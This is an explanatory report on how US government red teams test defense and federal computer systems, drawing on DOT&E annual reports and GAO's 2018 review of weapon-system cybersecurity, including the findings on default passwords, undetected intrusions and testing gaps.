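# Findings of government cyber red teams against US defense and federal systems

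## Who tests US government systems, and what a red team is

A cyber red team attacks a computer system with permission, imitating a chosen adversary to find out what that adversary could do. The US government has used red teams against its own weapon systems, military networks and civilian agencies for about three decades. The teams come mostly from the armed services, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. Much of what the public knows about the results comes from two offices that do no hacking themselves. One is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic testing and reports to Congress. The other is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

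The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) is the instruction that governs the military's teams. It defines a red team as a group, military, civilian or contractor, with authority to emulate a potential adversary against a particular mission and to demonstrate the operational impact of the weaknesses it finds. A list of flaws does not meet that definition. The team has to show a commander what the flaws would do to the mission. (The department has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025, but most of the record uses the older name.)

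### Eligible Receiver 97

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) lists a 1996 warning that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. The following year the Pentagon staged a demonstration. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) is the best public account of it, published with declassified records by the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group at George Washington University. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools from the internet, the team got into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command and control. Keith Abernethy, the team's chief targeting officer, said in the official after-action video that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that his side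 had used only about 30 percent of what it could have. Meanwhile, role-players staged a ship hijacking and hostage-takings. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for network defense, which later grew into US Cyber Command.

The evidence has limits. The records are mostly redacted slides, staffing memos and a tasking order, and the attacks on civilian power systems appear in them as part of the fictional scenario. Michael Sare, who led the red team, campaigned with Abernethy for the release, so the most vivid claims of success come from the attackers. Martelle doesn't say how many networks the red team tried to enter or how many it entered.

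### Four ways to test a system

A hypothetical supply depot ships aircraft parts and keeps its orders in a database. Its owners could have it tested in four ways, which differ in what the testers start with and what they deliver.

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks which required safeguards a depot has. In a vulnerability scan, a program checks the depot's network addresses against a catalog of known flaws and lists the machines that seem to have them. Some entries will be false alarms, and the list does not show which of the rest an intruder could use. To find out, testers conducting a penetration test try to break into a particular system, often with full knowledge of its design, and provide proof that certain weaknesses can be exploited. In a red-team assessment, the team imitates an adversary and pursues an objective, such as diverting a shipment, while the depot is operating and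 most of its staff do not know about the test. The team then reports whether it reached the objective, by what route, whether anyone noticed, and what happened to the depot's work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the government's security guidance, makes the same distinction between scanning and penetration testing. A bulletin on its testing guide (NIST, 2008) lists scanning among the techniques for finding potential vulnerabilities and penetration testing among those for confirming that they exist. The guide itself (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) covers both checking compliance with a policy and looking for flaws, which is one reason people confuse the two jobs.

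The depot could pass an audit and still lose the shipment to an attacker. An auditor can confirm that the depot has a firewall that blocks traffic from a hostile country. But an attacker can make the traffic appear to come from somewhere else, as GAO points out, or bypass the firewall by emailing a clerk malicious software that runs when the clerk clicks on it.

In Pentagon usage, "red team" is also an official status that a unit holds, and a unit with that status may test a system openly, in collaboration with its owners. A test by a red team therefore does not necessarily mean the defenders were unaware of it.

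### An attack and the defense against it

GAO simplifies a cyber attack into three steps (discover, implement and exploit) and lists the defender's steps as protect, detect, then respond and recover. Red-team reports usually divide an attack into more steps.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning what the target runs and where it is weak. From every public announcement of a security patch, attackers can learn where to look on machines that don't have it yet. They often first get in through such an unpatched flaw. In the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, intruders reached the personal data of more than 145 million people through a flaw in a common web application. A patch had been available since March, but the company had not applied it by mid-May.

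The first machine attackers break into is rarely the one they want. From an ordinary user's account, they look for higher privileges, such as an administrator's, and then for a way to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement. In 2013, attackers got into the retailer Target's systems through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. The payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with a system the attackers could reach, and they took data on 41 million customers.

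The intruder's last step is to carry out the objective, which may be to steal information, alter it, or stop the system from working. Security specialists call these attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker with full access may also wait for a better moment. Where a computer controls a machine, the harm can be physical. In 2015 researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component, crossed to the internal network that links its control units, and could then shut off the engine and work the brakes.

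The defender tries to stop these moves with firewalls, encryption, prompt patching and accounts limited to what each user's job requires. Engineers call layering such protections defense in depth, and many of the layers have to be designed in early. Since no set of barriers is perfect, the defender also keeps logs and checks them for unusual activity, such as a run of failed log-ins from a remote location. After spotting an intruder, the defender must end the attack and restore whatever it damaged. GAO took these steps from the test reports it reviewed. An alert watch officer can still catch a red team that gets past the barriers, so a good test records how well both the barriers and the monitoring worked.

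### Threat tiers

How much a break-in proves depends on whom the attackers were imitating. The Pentagon ranks adversaries in four tiers, which GAO describes as follows.

| Tier | What an attacker at this level can do |
|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organized cyber capability and knows nothing about the target beyond public information |
| Limited | Uses publicly available tools against easily reached, unencrypted networks that run common operating systems; plans ahead a little |
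| Moderate | Uses customized malware to gather intelligence widely, gets into more isolated networks, and sometimes causes limited effects on critical defense infrastructure |
| Advanced | May run long, complex operations that combine several intelligence sources to enter high-value networks, and may study a target in detail to do more damage |

A red team's success at the limited tier should worry a system's owner more than success at the advanced tier, because more adversaries could repeat it. If a team imitating a limited attacker fails, the test shows little about how the system would fare against a major intelligence service. In its 2018 review, GAO reported that testers had taken control of weapon systems. The finding drew attention because they had used relatively simple tools.

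The higher tiers require time as well as skill, and most exercises last a week or two. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, an account of the office's work with military commands in fiscal year 2023, describes longer red-team operations on military networks, which give the attackers time for stealthier reconnaissance. It also reports that the department's red teams were short of people, having lost many of their experienced operators over several years. An "advanced" adversary in an exercise may therefore be weaker than the label suggests.

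### Who does the testing, and by what right

Congress created the position of director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, and section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out its powers. The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can speak to the secretary of defense without anyone's clearance, has access to all the department's records that the job requires, can send observers to operational tests, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. The director can advise on developmental testing, the engineering trials during a system's design, but has no other responsibility for it.

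The same section is why a public record exists. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, which republishes the current text, shows that the director must report to Congress by January 31 each year and must supply a version fit for public release if the main report is classified or restricted. Congress had set that duty to end in January 2026 but removed the end date in 2021.

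DOT&E mostly oversees testing. It approves test plans and, by its own description, judges whether the threats in a test are adequate. The services' operational test agencies run the tests, and program offices, which manage the purchase of a system, are responsible for building security into it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law on operational testing, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and computer modeling alone does not count as an operational test.

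Red teams need their own authorization because breaking into a system without it is a crime. An earlier Department of Defense rule, *DoDI 8560.01* (2007), allowed teams to penetrate the department's systems only for readiness testing. Under the 2024 instruction, NSA certifies that a team can imitate an adversary with minimal risk to the network, and Cyber Command accredits it to operate across the department's networks. An official responsible for the network being tested must still authorize each event.

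Every certified team must be able to fill three roles unless it has a waiver. As a tester, it attacks systems that the department is still buying. As an assessor, it probes live networks while only a few insiders know about it. As an aggressor, it plays the enemy in a military exercise, at a pace that suits the people in training. The results of these roles are hard to compare because an aggressor, unlike a real enemy, may hold back so that the trainees learn something.

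On the civilian side, CISA runs red-team assessments of federal agencies and critical infrastructure. FISMA, the federal information security law, requires each agency to run a security program and have it independently evaluated every year. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, is responsible for this evaluation, which is closer to an audit than to an attack. Inspectors general also examine the red teams themselves. The 2024 instruction was written partly to close gaps that the Pentagon's inspector general had found in a 2020 audit of the red teams.

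### Rules of engagement and white cards

Before a test begins, the parties agree on written rules of engagement, which limit what the attackers may touch, how and for how long. For example, the rules for NSA's cyber defense exercise (NSA, 2016) distinguish active attacks, such as running an exploit, from passive ones, such as recording network traffic. Under these rules, any slowdown or reboot of the defenders' machines counts as denial of service, even if it is accidental. In military tests, a few insiders, called trusted agents, know about the operation and sign nondisclosure agreements. They help ensure that a real intrusion isn't mistaken for part of the exercise, and they may not tell colleagues when the exercise starts, what its targets are or which addresses the attackers use.

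Larger exercises also have a white cell, which the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines as the coordinators or facilitators of the activity. A white card is access or an effect that the white cell grants or simulates so that the attackers do not have to achieve it themselves.

Suppose the red team's objective at the invented depot is to send a crate of engine blades to the wrong port. Under the rules, the team has five days and may send deceptive e-mails to the clerks, but the fuel pumps and the clerks' home accounts are off limits. By Wednesday evening every e-mail has failed. Stopping there would leave the inner network untested, so the controllers give the team a clerk's password, which is a white card for access. On Friday the team gains the ability to change orders. It changes nothing, to avoid misdirecting real engine blades. Instead, the controllers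 use a white card for an effect, telling the depot's commander to proceed as if the crate were gone.

The outer defenses held for three days. The controllers then gave the red team a clerk's password, and from that account the team needed two more days to reach a position where it could have diverted the crate. "The red team diverted the shipment" would be a poor summary of that week. Still, there is a fair case for giving the team the password. DOT&E argues that a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any perimeter, given enough time, and on that view the controllers only saved the team some weeks of trying. But the test then doesn't measure how many weeks the team would have needed, or whether the depot would have caught it during them.

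## How a Pentagon cyber test of a new system is run

Suppose the Pentagon is buying a new ordering system for the supply depot in the earlier example. Before the depot depends on it, testers should examine it twice under realistic conditions. In a cooperative vulnerability assessment, they work openly with the people who run the system and list its weaknesses. In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks the system while clerks fill orders and defenders watch the network. In fiscal year 2018, DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational cyber tests across 38 acquisition programs.

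DOT&E set out this sequence in a memo to the services' test agencies, *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), which replaced an older six-step process. A 2018 version with the same title superseded that memo. In December 2024, DOT&E incorporated the 2018 version into a manual, DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which keeps both kinds of cyber test and also covers physical weapons, electromagnetic attack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The manual may soon change, since DOT&E promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to overhaul the department's test policy and manuals. The account of the measurements below relies on the 2014 memo, though it is no longer in force, because its attachments specify what testers record.

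### Testing during development

Engineers look for flaws well before either assessment. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, the current guidance page from the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, describes a cycle in which testers find a flaw, the program fixes it, and testers check the fix. Planners decide where to look by doing a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which combines the system's requirements, the likely threat, earlier test results, the points where an attacker could reach the system, and the parts the mission depends on. At the depot, such an assessment might show that the handheld scanners that update stock counts should be tested more than the staff calendar.

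The manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoW, 2026) has governed this work since February 25, 2026. Older reports use the vocabulary of the Pentagon's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, which divided testing into six phases. The phase called "cooperative vulnerability identification" took place during development and is easy to confuse with the later cooperative assessment. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, announced the retirement of the six phases and their terms in a notice for a webinar on the replacement guidance.

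Programs that did well in development still had to undergo operational testing. Under the 2014 rules, every system on DOT&E's oversight list that had a two-way data connection to an outside network, even an indirect one, had to go through both assessments. For systems without such a connection, the test agency chose a level of testing and DOT&E approved it case by case. DOT&E's testing requirement was also independent of the department's certification and accreditation process, so official permission to operate did not replace the tests.

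### The cooperative vulnerability assessment

Vulnerability assessors and penetration testers carry out the first assessment. They examine the ordering system in the setting where the depot will use it, with its normal operators and administrators present. They read the design documents, inspect the equipment, interview the staff, scan for known flaws, try to crack passwords and attempt some break-ins.

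Part of the work resembles an audit. The 2014 memo lists 16 basic safeguards for the team to verify. For example, the team checks whether administrators close accounts promptly, replace default passwords, install security patches, keep backups and review logs for signs of trouble.

The rest of the record concerns what an intruder could do. For each weakness, the testers write a description, a standard severity code, and the implications for protecting the system, detecting an attack, reacting to it and restoring service. For each technique they try, they note the starting point, the time it took, whether it worked, and how hard it was:

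- Low difficulty means that someone without formal training or material support could do it.
- Medium difficulty requires some of both.
- High difficulty requires state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state can provide.

The testers also record how many passwords they tried to crack and how many they cracked, along with the privileges each cracked password gave and why it was weak. One entry for the depot might describe a low-difficulty attack in which a tester on the warehouse network took four minutes to log in to a label printer with its default password and could then read the order database.

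The urgency of a recorded flaw depends partly on where the tester started. A flaw that a tester can exploit only from inside the warehouse is less urgent than one open to anyone on the internet, though it becomes urgent once an intruder has a clerk's account. DOT&E wanted the assessment to identify all significant vulnerabilities, but no test can guarantee that. In its 2018 review, GAO judged that the weaknesses the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total, partly because the tests had limits and some programs had not been tested.

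### Why the cooperative assessment comes first

DOT&E told test agencies to share the first team's results so that programs could correct deficiencies, and its planning checklist included whether the team would hand over its data before the adversarial assessment. If the depot changes the printer's password in time, the red team has to look for a harder way in, and the depot learns more from the team's limited time.

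The list also replaces some of the attacker's reconnaissance. A foreign intelligence service could study the ordering system for months, which a red team usually can't. DOT&E therefore let the red team use as much of the first team's data as it needed when it had too little opportunity for its own reconnaissance or might otherwise leave a critical vulnerability untried.

As with a white card for access, a successful attack then doesn't show how long an outsider would have needed. If the red team fails, the list helps explain why. The depot may have fixed its weaknesses, or the team may have run out of time while several were still open.

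### The adversarial assessment

For the second assessment, the test agency brings in an NSA-certified red team. The test plan must name the threat the team will portray, and DOT&E's checklist asked whether the intelligence community had validated that threat. Under the 2024 red-team instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency studies how real adversaries operate and develops threat profiles. If the profile describes an attacker who relies on deceptive e-mail and stolen passwords, the team should use those methods against the depot and try several routes.

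The test is supposed to include everyone whose work would affect the outcome of a real attack. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance 3.1a* (2018) lists operators, maintainers, network defenders, administrators and the help desk, as well as training, support documents and connected systems. The depot's own defenders take part, as do the higher-level teams that defend its network remotely. The clerks process a realistic load of orders, partly so that the red team can hide its traffic among normal activity. If attacking live equipment would be unsafe, the agency may use a simulation or a closed test network with DOT&E's approval.

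In a hypothetical test, the red team sends a deceptive e-mail at 9:00 on Tuesday and controls a clerk's account by 9:40. It has administrator privileges by 14:40 and starts corrupting practice orders at 15:00. A watch officer notices the administrator account at 16:10 and locks it at 18:10. The depot completes 120 of the 200 practice orders due that day and returns to normal at noon on Wednesday. The testers would record the following under the headings of the 2014 memo.

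| Heading | What testers measure | Result at the invented depot |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Each attack's difficulty, time and success | 40 minutes to gain a user account; 5 more hours to gain administrator privileges |
| Detect | Time to detect each intrusion or gain in privileges | First intrusion missed; administrator account noticed after 90 minutes |
| React | Time to mitigate what defenders detected | 2 hours |
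| Restore | Time to bring back the lost capability | 21 hours from the first corrupted order |
| Mission effects | Loss of performance in the unit's actual job | 40 percent fewer orders completed |

Testers also record how an attack was detected, because an automatic alert is more likely than a clerk's chance guess to catch the next one. They log each white card and when the controllers issued it. DOT&E told agencies to use white cards only when the red team could not get in or when a system was too fragile or too important to attack for real.

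### From measurements to a judgment of cyber survivability

The Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR (2025), lists the steps for handling test data in its cyber handbook. The team returns its data, a scoring board considers the data on cyber survivability, OPTEVFOR delivers the data to DOT&E, and further groups review the evaluation. DOT&E requires enough detail to analyze the results itself. It uses them in deciding whether a system is effective (does the job), suitable (works reliably for the troops who use and maintain it) and survivable (lets them carry on under attack).

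Under the 2024 manual, evaluators assess survivability by looking at prevention, mitigation and recovery. At the depot, they would ask whether the system and its defenders could keep the attacker from doing harm, whether the staff could limit the effect of the weaknesses the attacker used, and whether the depot could recover during the mission and afterward. In the invented test, prevention failed and mitigation worked late. Whether recovery after 21 hours is soon enough depends on what the depot is for. A day's delay to routine spare parts might be tolerable, but the same delay in an air-defense system could lose a battle.

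For this reason the 2014 memo sets no universal pass mark. DOT&E wanted testers to measure an attack's effect with the same measures they already used for the system's ordinary performance, such as orders completed. Where they could not measure the effect safely, independent experts would rate it as minor, major or severe. An expert's rating is weaker evidence than a count of missing orders, and program officials may dispute it more easily. The officials GAO interviewed for its 2018 review discounted some test results as unrealistic.

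| | Cooperative vulnerability assessment | Adversarial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' part | Help the testers examine the system | Try to detect the attack, stop it and recover |
| Main result | A list of weaknesses, with evidence of which ones testers could exploit | A timed record of the attack, the response and the damage to the mission |
| Can show | How many weaknesses the testers found and how hard each is to use | Whether a particular attack could disrupt the unit's work |
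| Cannot show | Whether defenders would notice a hidden intruder | That routes the red team did not try are safe |

Test results can also go out of date. GAO cautions that a weakness found during development may be gone by the time the military fields the system, and a software update can add new ones. Under the 2024 manual, programs therefore repeat cooperative tests for successive acquisition decisions, along with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing functions. Whether they repeat the adversarial test depends on the acquisition pathway, the set of rules under which the department is buying the system. A program could therefore have a recent list of weaknesses but an old record of how its defenders performed.

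### How red teams are certified

The head of the military service or agency that owns a red team nominates it for certification. NSA evaluates the team using a certification handbook and scoring metrics, then recommends to Cyber Command whether to accredit it. The Pentagon's chief information officer settles any challenge to the decision.

These rules come from the 2024 instruction, which overrides any conflicting parts of a 2013 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense has NSA review the certification standards every year, or more often if needed. The standards also cover outside specialists who join a certified team for an event. The review matters because attackers' methods change, and a team that could imitate a foreign service well in 2013 might do so poorly now.

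### Where the process breaks: DCAPES

Air Force planners use the Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) to work out which people and equipment to send where in a crisis. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) ran the initial operational test of the system's latest increment from February to September 2024. According to DOT&E's *Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) Increment 2B*, an entry in the March 2026 annual report, AFOTEC departed from the test plan and collected only surveys. It did not give them to a representative sample of users and mission owners, or collect the data that DOT&E had specified when approving the plan.

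DOT&E concluded that the data were inadequate to judge the system's effectiveness, suitability or cyber survivability. A planner's questionnaire answers can't show how quickly an intruder would reach the deployment data, or whether a defender would notice. In the same annual report, DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to learn about operators' workload, fatigue and frustration.

The Air Force approved full deployment in December 2024 anyway. Before that decision, DOT&E's *DCAPES Inc. 2B*, the previous year's entry, had reported the departure from the test plan and recommended that the Air Force make sure the data were adequate. DOT&E could approve the test plan and object to the test, but the decision to deploy belonged to the Air Force, which had delegated it to the executive in charge of its business software programs.

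In July 2025 DOT&E removed DCAPES from its oversight list after nearly ten years. The program had moved to the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway and was issuing quarterly updates after developmental testing, with no major upgrades planned. The program office has replaced AFOTEC with the Joint Interoperability Test Command, and DOT&E recommends that it keep assessing the updates. The operational test should have established whether DCAPES is easy to attack, but it did not produce the evidence, and the Air Force deployed the system without it.

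### Where the process breaks: the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture

Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture is a collection of systems for planning, rehearsing and conducting cyber operations. Its components include a data platform, a command-and-control system, a training environment and a shared platform for launching operations. The components have separate development schedules and change often.

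DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, also from the March 2026 report, states that nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal year 2024 or 2025. Some components had limited tests in 2025, mostly of cyber resilience, including several of the shared platform. DOT&E still lacked the data to evaluate whether the whole architecture could support its missions under cyber attack. Tests of single components can't provide that data, because an intruder in one component may reach another through the connections between them.

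The cause here, unlike in the DCAPES case, is that the services' test agencies cannot keep up with continually changing software, so the services field new capabilities with too little testing. DOT&E approved a test strategy for the architecture in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, and Cyber Command has chosen a lead test agency. DOT&E also repeated its advice from the two previous annual reports, including that operational tests be held on a regular schedule, which it now recommends starting in fiscal year 2026.

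DOT&E's broader remedy is to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that evaluators can use data from a program's whole life. That could help with the architecture, where a separate test may be out of date before anyone finishes the report. It would have helped less with DCAPES, where AFOTEC had an approved plan and several months to carry it out. Merging the tests could also give evaluators more data from engineers' trials and less from defenders under attack, unless DOT&E insists on both.

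## What testers found in weapon systems under development

The central finding of GAO's October 2018 review was that Pentagon testers routinely found flaws that could cripple a mission, and found them in nearly all the new weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. Using fairly simple tools, the testers took full or partial control of weapons, mostly without the operators noticing. GAO does not publish a success rate, the number of systems tested, the number taken over, or the number of failed attempts. DOT&E's annual reports include some counts, but mostly of flaws rather than successful attacks.

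### How GAO did its review

GAO did the work from July 2017 to October 2018 at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It read reports of cyber assessments on selected weapon systems, including at least one program from each service and several kinds of system, such as aircraft, ships and communications. GAO uses "weapon systems" to mean major acquisition programs, which at the time were mostly those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy.

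GAO also interviewed the services' test organizations, NSA, outside experts and nine program offices. It chose the nine programs to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other weapons. The sample can show how a problem arises, but GAO calls it non-generalizable, meaning it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Because the weaknesses of particular weapons are classified, GAO withheld the names of the systems and program offices, kept some examples vague, and promised Congress a classified briefing. The Pentagon reviewed the report before release. Readers can't tell whether a given password protected a warship or a radio, so it is hard to judge how much harm an intruder could have done with it.

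### Getting in and taking control

In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security, because an adversary who can spend months or years on a target won't care whether guessing a password takes hours or days. GAO kept the example only to show how easy the break-in was.

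Several weapon programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password. Testers looked up the passwords on the internet and gained administrator privileges for that software. Several teams also used free information or software they had downloaded to get past security controls.

On another system, the designers had limited each account to what the user's job required, but the system's internal traffic was unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in that traffic and log in with them.

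Once inside, teams could often move through a system and raise their privileges until they controlled some or all of it. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and disrupted the system to see how the operators would react. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

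Scanning, a basic step that takes little skill, made parts of some systems shut down. In one case, the testers had to stop for safety reasons.

One system did better than others. It kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and "near-siders", people who aren't authorized to use a system but can physically reach it, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship. The same weapon could therefore pass or fail depending on where the rules of engagement let the team start.

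Some of the flaws testers found were already known. In one weapon program, developers had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same flaws to take control of the system.

### What the operators noticed

Some test teams finished without anyone detecting them, including one that operated for several weeks and another that was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide.

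Operators often had evidence of the testers' attacks but did not use it. Several teams' actions appeared in system logs that the operators did not review, and one system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs. In other tests, the intrusion detection software correctly flagged the attackers, but the users did not know it had. On one system the warning was always red, and the operators had learned to ignore it.

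One team imitated a denial-of-service attack by rebooting a system, briefly putting it out of action. The operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed without explanation. A better alarm might not have helped them much, since they already knew the system was down and assumed it was another routine crash.

GAO doesn't report how many teams the defenders caught. It gives examples of several ways detection can fail, but these can't show which is most common.

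### What the operators could do about it

When operators didn't detect an attack, the testers told them what had happened and watched what they did next, so that the test could still cover their response. But response times measured this way leave out the time before anyone notices the attack, which is the delay that would matter most in a real one.

In one test, the operators noticed the intrusion attempts and took steps to block them, but the test team easily got around those steps. In another, the team compromised a weapon system and the operators needed outside help to restore it. That help might be slow to reach a unit at sea or in combat.

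### How much "nearly all" covers

GAO's "nearly all" claim covers every major program that had an operational test between 2012 and 2017, but its auditors read the reports for only a selection of systems. GAO also cites DOT&E's annual report for 2017, which stated that tests consistently found mission-critical vulnerabilities in acquisition programs. The claim therefore seems to rest partly on the judgment of the office that oversees the tests. GAO uses "most" in the heading above these findings and "nearly all" in the text.

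The claim covers only programs that had been tested. Some programs had not been tested because they were too early in development, some because they had entered service before the Defense Department emphasized penetration testing, and others because officials feared a test would interrupt operations. GAO notes that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones.

### DOT&E's counts of flaws

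*Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2013, comes closest to giving a public rate of vulnerabilities. It covers 33 programs whose operational tests in fiscal 2012 and 2013 included a cyber assessment. Testers found more than 400 vulnerabilities, or about 12 per program. Roughly half were serious, meaning that they could allow a debilitating compromise of the system. About three-quarters of the systems, or about 25, had at least one serious vulnerability.

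These figures come from vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, so a serious flaw counted whether or not a red team used it to disrupt a mission. They don't contradict GAO's "nearly all", because GAO's period was about four years longer and its term "mission-critical" may not match DOT&E's severity category.

The most common serious flaws were unpatched software, configurations with known weaknesses, and default passwords. Most of them did not need a realistic battle test to find. DOT&E calculated that engineers could have found 89 percent of the 400 during development, and that only about 11 percent required an operational test. (Elsewhere in the same chapter it states that programs could and should have identified all of them earlier, which doesn't fit its own figure.)

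DOT&E could not tell whether developers had missed these flaws or had found them and failed to fix them. If developers missed them, programs need better testing during development; otherwise, someone has to make programs act on the results they already have.

The chapter includes one case where early testing worked. The Battle Control System-Fixed is a command-and-control system that the United States and Canada use for air defense. During development, testers found gaps in its defenses caused by configuration problems in its servers, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Many of these problems arose because poor documentation made the software hard to install and configure properly. The program delayed the operational test while it and the contractor fixed the problems and checked the fixes.

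DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, a separate chapter covering 2013, reviewed data from 21 systems. It similarly concluded that programs could have found and resolved the majority of the cyber problems in earlier testing, though it gave no percentage. Most of the problems came from passwords, software configuration, missing patches or weaknesses in the systems' networks.

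### One year, several different answers

*Cybersecurity*, a chapter in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2014, reported significant vulnerabilities on nearly every acquisition program that had an operational cyber test. That result counts only programs that had such a test. DOT&E's specialists observed tests and reviewed data for 21 systems that year.

The 2014 edition of DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* used a stricter threshold, counting only problems serious enough to worsen DOT&E's assessment of a program's effectiveness, suitability or cybersecurity. Of 48 programs that had an operational test, five had new cyber problems of that kind and four had known ones, so at most nine programs, or fewer than one in five, had either.

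Part of the gap probably comes from the denominator, because the 48 are all the programs that had any operational test. The rest suggests that a significant vulnerability in a system did not necessarily determine DOT&E's verdict on the program. Someone citing the 2014 report could accurately write either "nearly every program" or "fewer than one in five", which would give readers very different impressions.

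C4ISRNET's *Audit finds gaps in cybersecurity of critical DoD systems* (2015) quoted Michael Gilmore, then the director, on tests of more than 40 systems, which still found flaws that earlier technical testing could have addressed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Cybersecurity Still Needs Much Work*, many of the problems involved unnecessary network services, badly installed or outdated software, and weak passwords.

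| Fiscal year | What DOT&E counted | Result | Could programs have acted earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 33 programs with a cyber assessment in their operational test | More than 400 flaws, about half serious; about three-quarters of systems had a serious one | Yes, for 89 percent of the flaws |
| 2013 | 21 systems with observed cyber tests | Mostly password, configuration, patching and network weaknesses | Yes, for the majority |
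| 2014 | Programs with an operational cyber test | Significant vulnerabilities on nearly every program | Yes, but DOT&E gives no percentage |
| 2014 | 48 programs with any operational test | New cyber problems that hurt the assessment in 5; known ones in 4 | The 4 were known before the test |
| 2017 | Acquisition programs, as GAO cites the report | Mission-critical vulnerabilities found "consistently" | No figure cited |

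These rows don't show a trend because the groups and thresholds differ from one to another. Testing also increased over these years, so a higher total of flaws in a later year could be the result of more testing.

The causes stayed much the same. In 2014, as in GAO's review, testers needed only novice or intermediate techniques to find nearly all the vulnerabilities. DOT&E noted that program managers had worked on flaws from earlier years, but testing found new ones. Some past repairs had required changes to a system's architecture or hardware, which are harder to make late in development. Other programs had planned so poorly that they had too little time to finish the cooperative test, make repairs and then undergo the red team's test.

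### What the tests left out

Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks. External factors cut one short, leaving the team 41 hours with the system. Because time was limited, testers looked for the easiest or most effective way in and did not explore other routes. DOT&E told GAO that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities.

In the tests GAO reviewed, testers also tended to imitate attackers in the nascent to moderate tiers. The tests generally did not cover industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as a ship's engines and fire suppression, and none covered counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks to reach the weapon it was testing, and a third worked in a laboratory where it had to simulate outside communications.

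Each of these limits makes it more likely that testers missed flaws. Some program officials complained that the tests instead overstated the risk, because testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. But flaws such as default passwords exist whether or not testers get that help.

The testers seldom had to go beyond simple flaws, so the evidence is much stronger on basic weaknesses than on how these weapons would fare against an advanced attacker once programs had fixed those flaws.

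### Why the flaws lasted until operational testing

GAO traced the problem to how the Pentagon bought weapons. For years the department had concentrated on protecting its networks and business computers. Until a few years before the review, its main requirements policy did not include surviving a cyber attack in a weapon's key performance parameters, the capabilities a program must deliver. Many weapons therefore began development without high-level cybersecurity requirements, and officials compared competing designs without considering which would be easier to attack.

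According to DOT&E and the services' test agencies, before about 2014 some program offices argued that they should not be tested on cybersecurity because they had no requirement for it. Other officials did not believe that cybersecurity applied to weapons at all.

A weapon with no direct internet connection can still exchange data by radio, radar, USB device or compact disc, and it may depend on a power or logistics system that is online. Many program officials felt safer without a direct connection, but experts and testers told GAO that officials had generally not understood all the ways information flowed in and out of their systems.

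Patching is harder on a weapon than on an office computer, which may help explain why unpatched software led DOT&E's list. Officials at one program were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. An update to one component may disrupt others, and a fault could bring down an aircraft. Some deployed systems must return to particular places to receive updates. GAO accepted that there can be good reasons to delay a patch, but the weapon operates with a known vulnerability until the patch is installed.

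### What has changed since

Between 2014 and the publication of GAO's review, the department issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides to make weapons more secure. A 2015 change to the requirements manual made programs plan for operating in a degraded cyber environment. In 2017 the main acquisition instruction made cybersecurity a requirement for all programs throughout a system's life. The policies also began to stress resilience, the ability to keep the most important functions running during an attack.

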